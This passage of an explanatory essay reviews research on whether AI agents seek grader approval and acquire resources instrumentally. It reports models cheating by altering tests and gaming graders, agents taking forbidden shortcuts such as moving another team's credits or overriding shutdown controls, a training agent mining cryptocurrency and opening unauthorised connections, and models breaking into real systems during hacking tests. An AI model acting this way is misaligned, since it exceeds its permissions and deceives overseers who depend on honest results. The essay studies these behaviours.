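Learning to cheat had a similar effect. Redwood Research had trained two models that cheated on coding tasks by changing the tests. For one of them, based on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, the average gap in favour of the grader was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. For the other, based on Kimi K2.5, it was 15 points, compared with 2. The invented documents never mentioned how these models cheated.

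This is much better evidence of a goal than the self-grading experiment. The late o3 snapshot kept or broke its promise depending on what it believed the grader wanted, whereas a fixed habit would have produced the same behaviour in both copies of a model. The snapshot also went against what it believed the company's leadership wanted, so its behaviour was probably not a misguided attempt to serve the developers.

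Approval may still be an instrumental goal. Højmark and colleagues point out that their measure can't distinguish a model that pursues approval for its own sake from one that does so to protect another aim, for example by avoiding retraining. Their evidence of an increase during training comes from a single run of a model that OpenAI has since replaced, and mostly from short programming tasks. Training on invented documents could have changed the models in other ways, although that wouldn't easily explain why the late snapshot responded much more than the early one.

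Newer models show related signs. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8 contained internal signs that the model was aware of a grader, even though neither the instructions nor the model had mentioned grading. When Anthropic suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward in training. Thinking about the grader had therefore helped it earn reward, as TurnTrout's critics would expect.

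Training with reward can produce models that aim at a grader's approval, at least some of the time. It doesn't follow that they value the stored number that records their reward. The o3 snapshots acted to get their current answer accepted. None of these experiments offered a model a longer record in which to store its reward, and none found a model that cared about the memory holding that reward.

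### Shortcuts that take someone else's resources

An agent might gather resources whether or not it values reward, since Omohundro's argument applies to almost any goal. A good test has to show that the agent took something it wasn't supposed to and hadn't just misread its instructions. Earlier tests often left this unclear. In one set of experiments, models solving maths problems frequently sabotaged their own shutdown, but later analysis attributed much of this to ambiguous instructions. The models may have taken the instruction to finish the problems too literally.

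In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) tried to avoid this problem. They consider InstrumentalEval, a 2025 benchmark for instrumental goals, too narrow, and say it tests partly what models can do and partly what they tend to do. Their own benchmark has seven workplace tasks, each with an approved procedure and a shortcut. In one task, a team is about to exceed its cloud budget, and the agent can ask for an extension or take credits from another team without approval. In another, the agent must submit a job to a cluster of graphics processors before a deadline, and can use a higher-quota account that isn't assigned to it. Other shortcuts involve overriding maintenance or shutdown controls.

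Ten models attempted every task three times in each of eight versions, which makes 1,680 runs. They took the shortcut in 86 of them, or 5.1%. The rate depended heavily on the version:

| Version of the tasks | Shortcuts taken in 210 runs |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, approved procedure works | 4 |
| The same, but the task is described as critical | 4 |
| Rules about the shortcut are vague | 14 |
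| Shortcut allowed and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut allowed but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, approved procedure blocked | 37 |

The agents were much more likely to take an allowed shortcut when it helped with the task, so they weren't collecting credits or quota out of habit. This is instrumental behaviour in the ordinary sense. Thorstad's distinction between usefulness and pursuit still matters, because the agents usually left even a useful shortcut alone. In 18 of the 86 cases, the rules allowed the shortcut, so those agents weren't disobeying anyone.

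The behaviour varied widely between models. Two Gemini models produced 57 of the 86 cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 produced none. It also varied between tasks. The task with a shortcut that would have gained an agent more computing power was one of four that together produced only 13 cases in 960 runs.

In the budget task, the model GLM-5.1 took only the credits its team still needed. With the approved procedure blocked, it first cut the team's cloud use as far as it safely could. The team was still 500 credits short, so the model moved that amount from another team and reported the transfer. GPT-5.5, in the same position, reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

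Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues reviewed all 86 cases and confirmed that in 83 the agent had taken a shortcut to complete the task. In 74 of those, the agent had tried the approved procedure first. They found no direct evidence that any model was planning strategically against its users. In a follow-up with the two Gemini models, the agents took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the approved procedure was blocked, but in only 4 of 18 after a reminder of the rules. Much of the behaviour was therefore easy to prevent, though the sample is small.

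### Acquisition beyond what a task needs

In the budget task, the agent needed credits to succeed. In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) instead tested whether agents acquire more than their tasks require. They put seven models in charge of a Linux computer and gave them maintenance jobs in batches of ten, for 2,800 jobs in total. For example, an agent asked to create a user account with limited access could also give itself extra privileges.

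An automated judge scored each job for several kinds of power-seeking. The average score for resource acquisition was 0.87%. This category includes collecting unnecessary data and exploring the network, so the score doesn't mean that agents took extra computing power in 0.87% of jobs. GPT-5 mini scored highest, at 3.7%, but scored only 0.8% for power-seeking overall. The judge therefore seems not to have counted most of that model's resource acquisition as power-seeking when it considered the behaviour as a whole.

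The judge flagged 51 jobs for power-seeking, and human reviewers confirmed 40 of them. After correcting for the judge's errors, Azarm and colleagues estimated the rate at between 0 and 5.6%, depending on the model. As a check, they told Gemini 2.5 Pro to seek extra privileges and ignore termination signals. The judge flagged all 40 of those runs, so it can detect blatant cases, but it may still miss subtle ones. The reviewers checked only a sample of the jobs that it had passed. The judge was itself Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the seven models tested.

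Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest corrected rate, partly because it sometimes finished one job, guessed what the next one involved and started work without instructions. It could do this because it could see the names of the remaining jobs. This looks more like a mistake about what its instructions covered, made easier by the design of the test, than an attempt to extend its authority.

Claude Opus 4.6 showed a clearer instrumental pattern. In some versions, the instructions included a warning that the agent would be terminated if it passed fewer than 70% of its tests. Opus often checked its pass rate, and when the rate fell below the threshold, it went back to repair earlier jobs and openly stated why. The threat gave the agent a reason to protect its position, and it did so by doing more of its assigned work. The threat didn't make the models more power-seeking overall. The judge flagged 1%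 of jobs when the threat was the only addition to the instructions, compared with 2% with no additions.

Power-seeking was more common on long jobs, with a rate of 8.7% for jobs that took 16 to 20 turns and 1% for those that took five or fewer. Agents that are stuck may try more drastic measures, which would fit the effect of blocking the approved procedure in *Instrumental Choices*. But longer jobs also give an agent more chances to do something the judge will flag, and they may give Gemini 2.5 Pro more chances to hallucinate.

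### The agent that mined cryptocurrency

In *Let It Flow* (2025), a team affiliated with Alibaba reported unrequested resource acquisition during the training of its programming agent, ROME. A firewall had flagged suspicious traffic from the team's training servers, including attempts to reach internal systems and patterns typical of cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected an outside attacker or a configuration error, but the alerts kept returning over several training runs.

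The traffic that set off the alerts coincided with recorded episodes in which the agent was running code. The logs showed that the agent had started the actions itself. It had diverted some of the graphics processors from training to cryptocurrency mining, and in one case it had opened an unauthorised connection to an outside machine. The agent had not been told to do any of this, and its tasks did not require it.

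Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) brought the case to wider attention. Its title suggests that the agent planned to escape and make money, which goes well beyond the team's account. *Let It Flow* calls the events "instrumental side effects" of letting an agent use tools during reinforcement learning. The paper doesn't say how often they occurred, compare ROME with other agents, or identify what the agent was trying to achieve.

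It is therefore premature to call the mining instrumental. Money would be an instrumental goal for ROME only if the agent could use it to complete its tasks or protect itself, and the account of the incident mentions no use of the proceeds. Mining also took processors away from the agent's own training. ROME might instead have reproduced a pattern from the code it was trained on, some of which presumably concerned mining. Training could also have reinforced a random action that happened to accompany success. The logs support the claim that the agent did the mining, but they don't rule out these explanations.

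### What developers find in their own monitoring

Developers can monitor models at work on a much larger scale than the 1,680 runs in *Instrumental Choices* or the 2,800 jobs in *SysAdmin*. Anthropic reported overreach, such as working with checks disabled, in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored from its 2026 model Claude Mythos 5.1. It attributed these cases to the model trying to complete the user's task and found no sign of an independent goal. An outside tester also saw the model exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files it shouldn't have been able to reach. Anthropic rated that incident low in severity.

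A rate of 0.01% would still mean up to 100 cases per million outputs, and the rate covers only what the monitoring could detect. A developer that classifies an action as overeager help is also judging its motive, and outsiders can't easily check that judgement. But the explanation fits the pattern in *Instrumental Choices*, where nearly all the confirmed shortcuts followed a failed attempt to do the job properly.

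More serious cases arose when Anthropic tested its models' hacking skills. Anthropic has described four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. It found three by searching about 141,000 transcripts in which the model might have had internet access. The first search missed some relevant transcripts, and Anthropic found the fourth incident, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, in a second search.

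In tests like these, the models are asked to break into computer systems, but the systems they reached were not among the intended targets. The models might have carried the instruction too far, or they might have been willing to ignore its limits when the limits got in the way. In either case, breaking into a computer as part of a hacking exercise is different from seeking its processing power or memory for another purpose.

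### The distance from large-scale acquisition

The amounts in these cases are tiny compared with what the theory describes. GLM-5.1 took 500 credits in a simulated budget, and ROME used processors that its developers had already installed. Unlike Bostrom's hypothetical self-copying probes, neither agent used the resources it gained to acquire more.

The agents in *Instrumental Choices* also acquired resources later than Omohundro's chess robot, which gathers them early. They mostly began with the approved procedure and took what they needed only when it failed or stalled.

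Part of this difference comes from the tests. *SysAdmin* allows up to 25 turns for each job and ends after ten jobs, so even a perfect planner might have little reason to stock up on resources. Azarm and colleagues suggest running tests for days or weeks, in which control over a computer could become a real advantage. Low rates in short tests are therefore weak evidence about what a patient agent would do. The models in both benchmarks are also several releases old.

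An agent might also behave better because it suspects it is being tested. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found clear signs of this suspicion in only 11 of their 1,680 transcripts, but a model could have suspicions that it doesn't express.

Longer tests and more capable models could raise the rates of resource acquisition without producing the kind of agent the theory describes. In most of the confirmed cases so far, the agent takes what it needs to finish a particular job. An agent that takes 500 credits to cover a shortfall of 500 has no use for more. It would have reason to acquire a planet's worth of resources only if more resources could always improve its results, as they could if its job were to make a mathematical proof as certain as possible.
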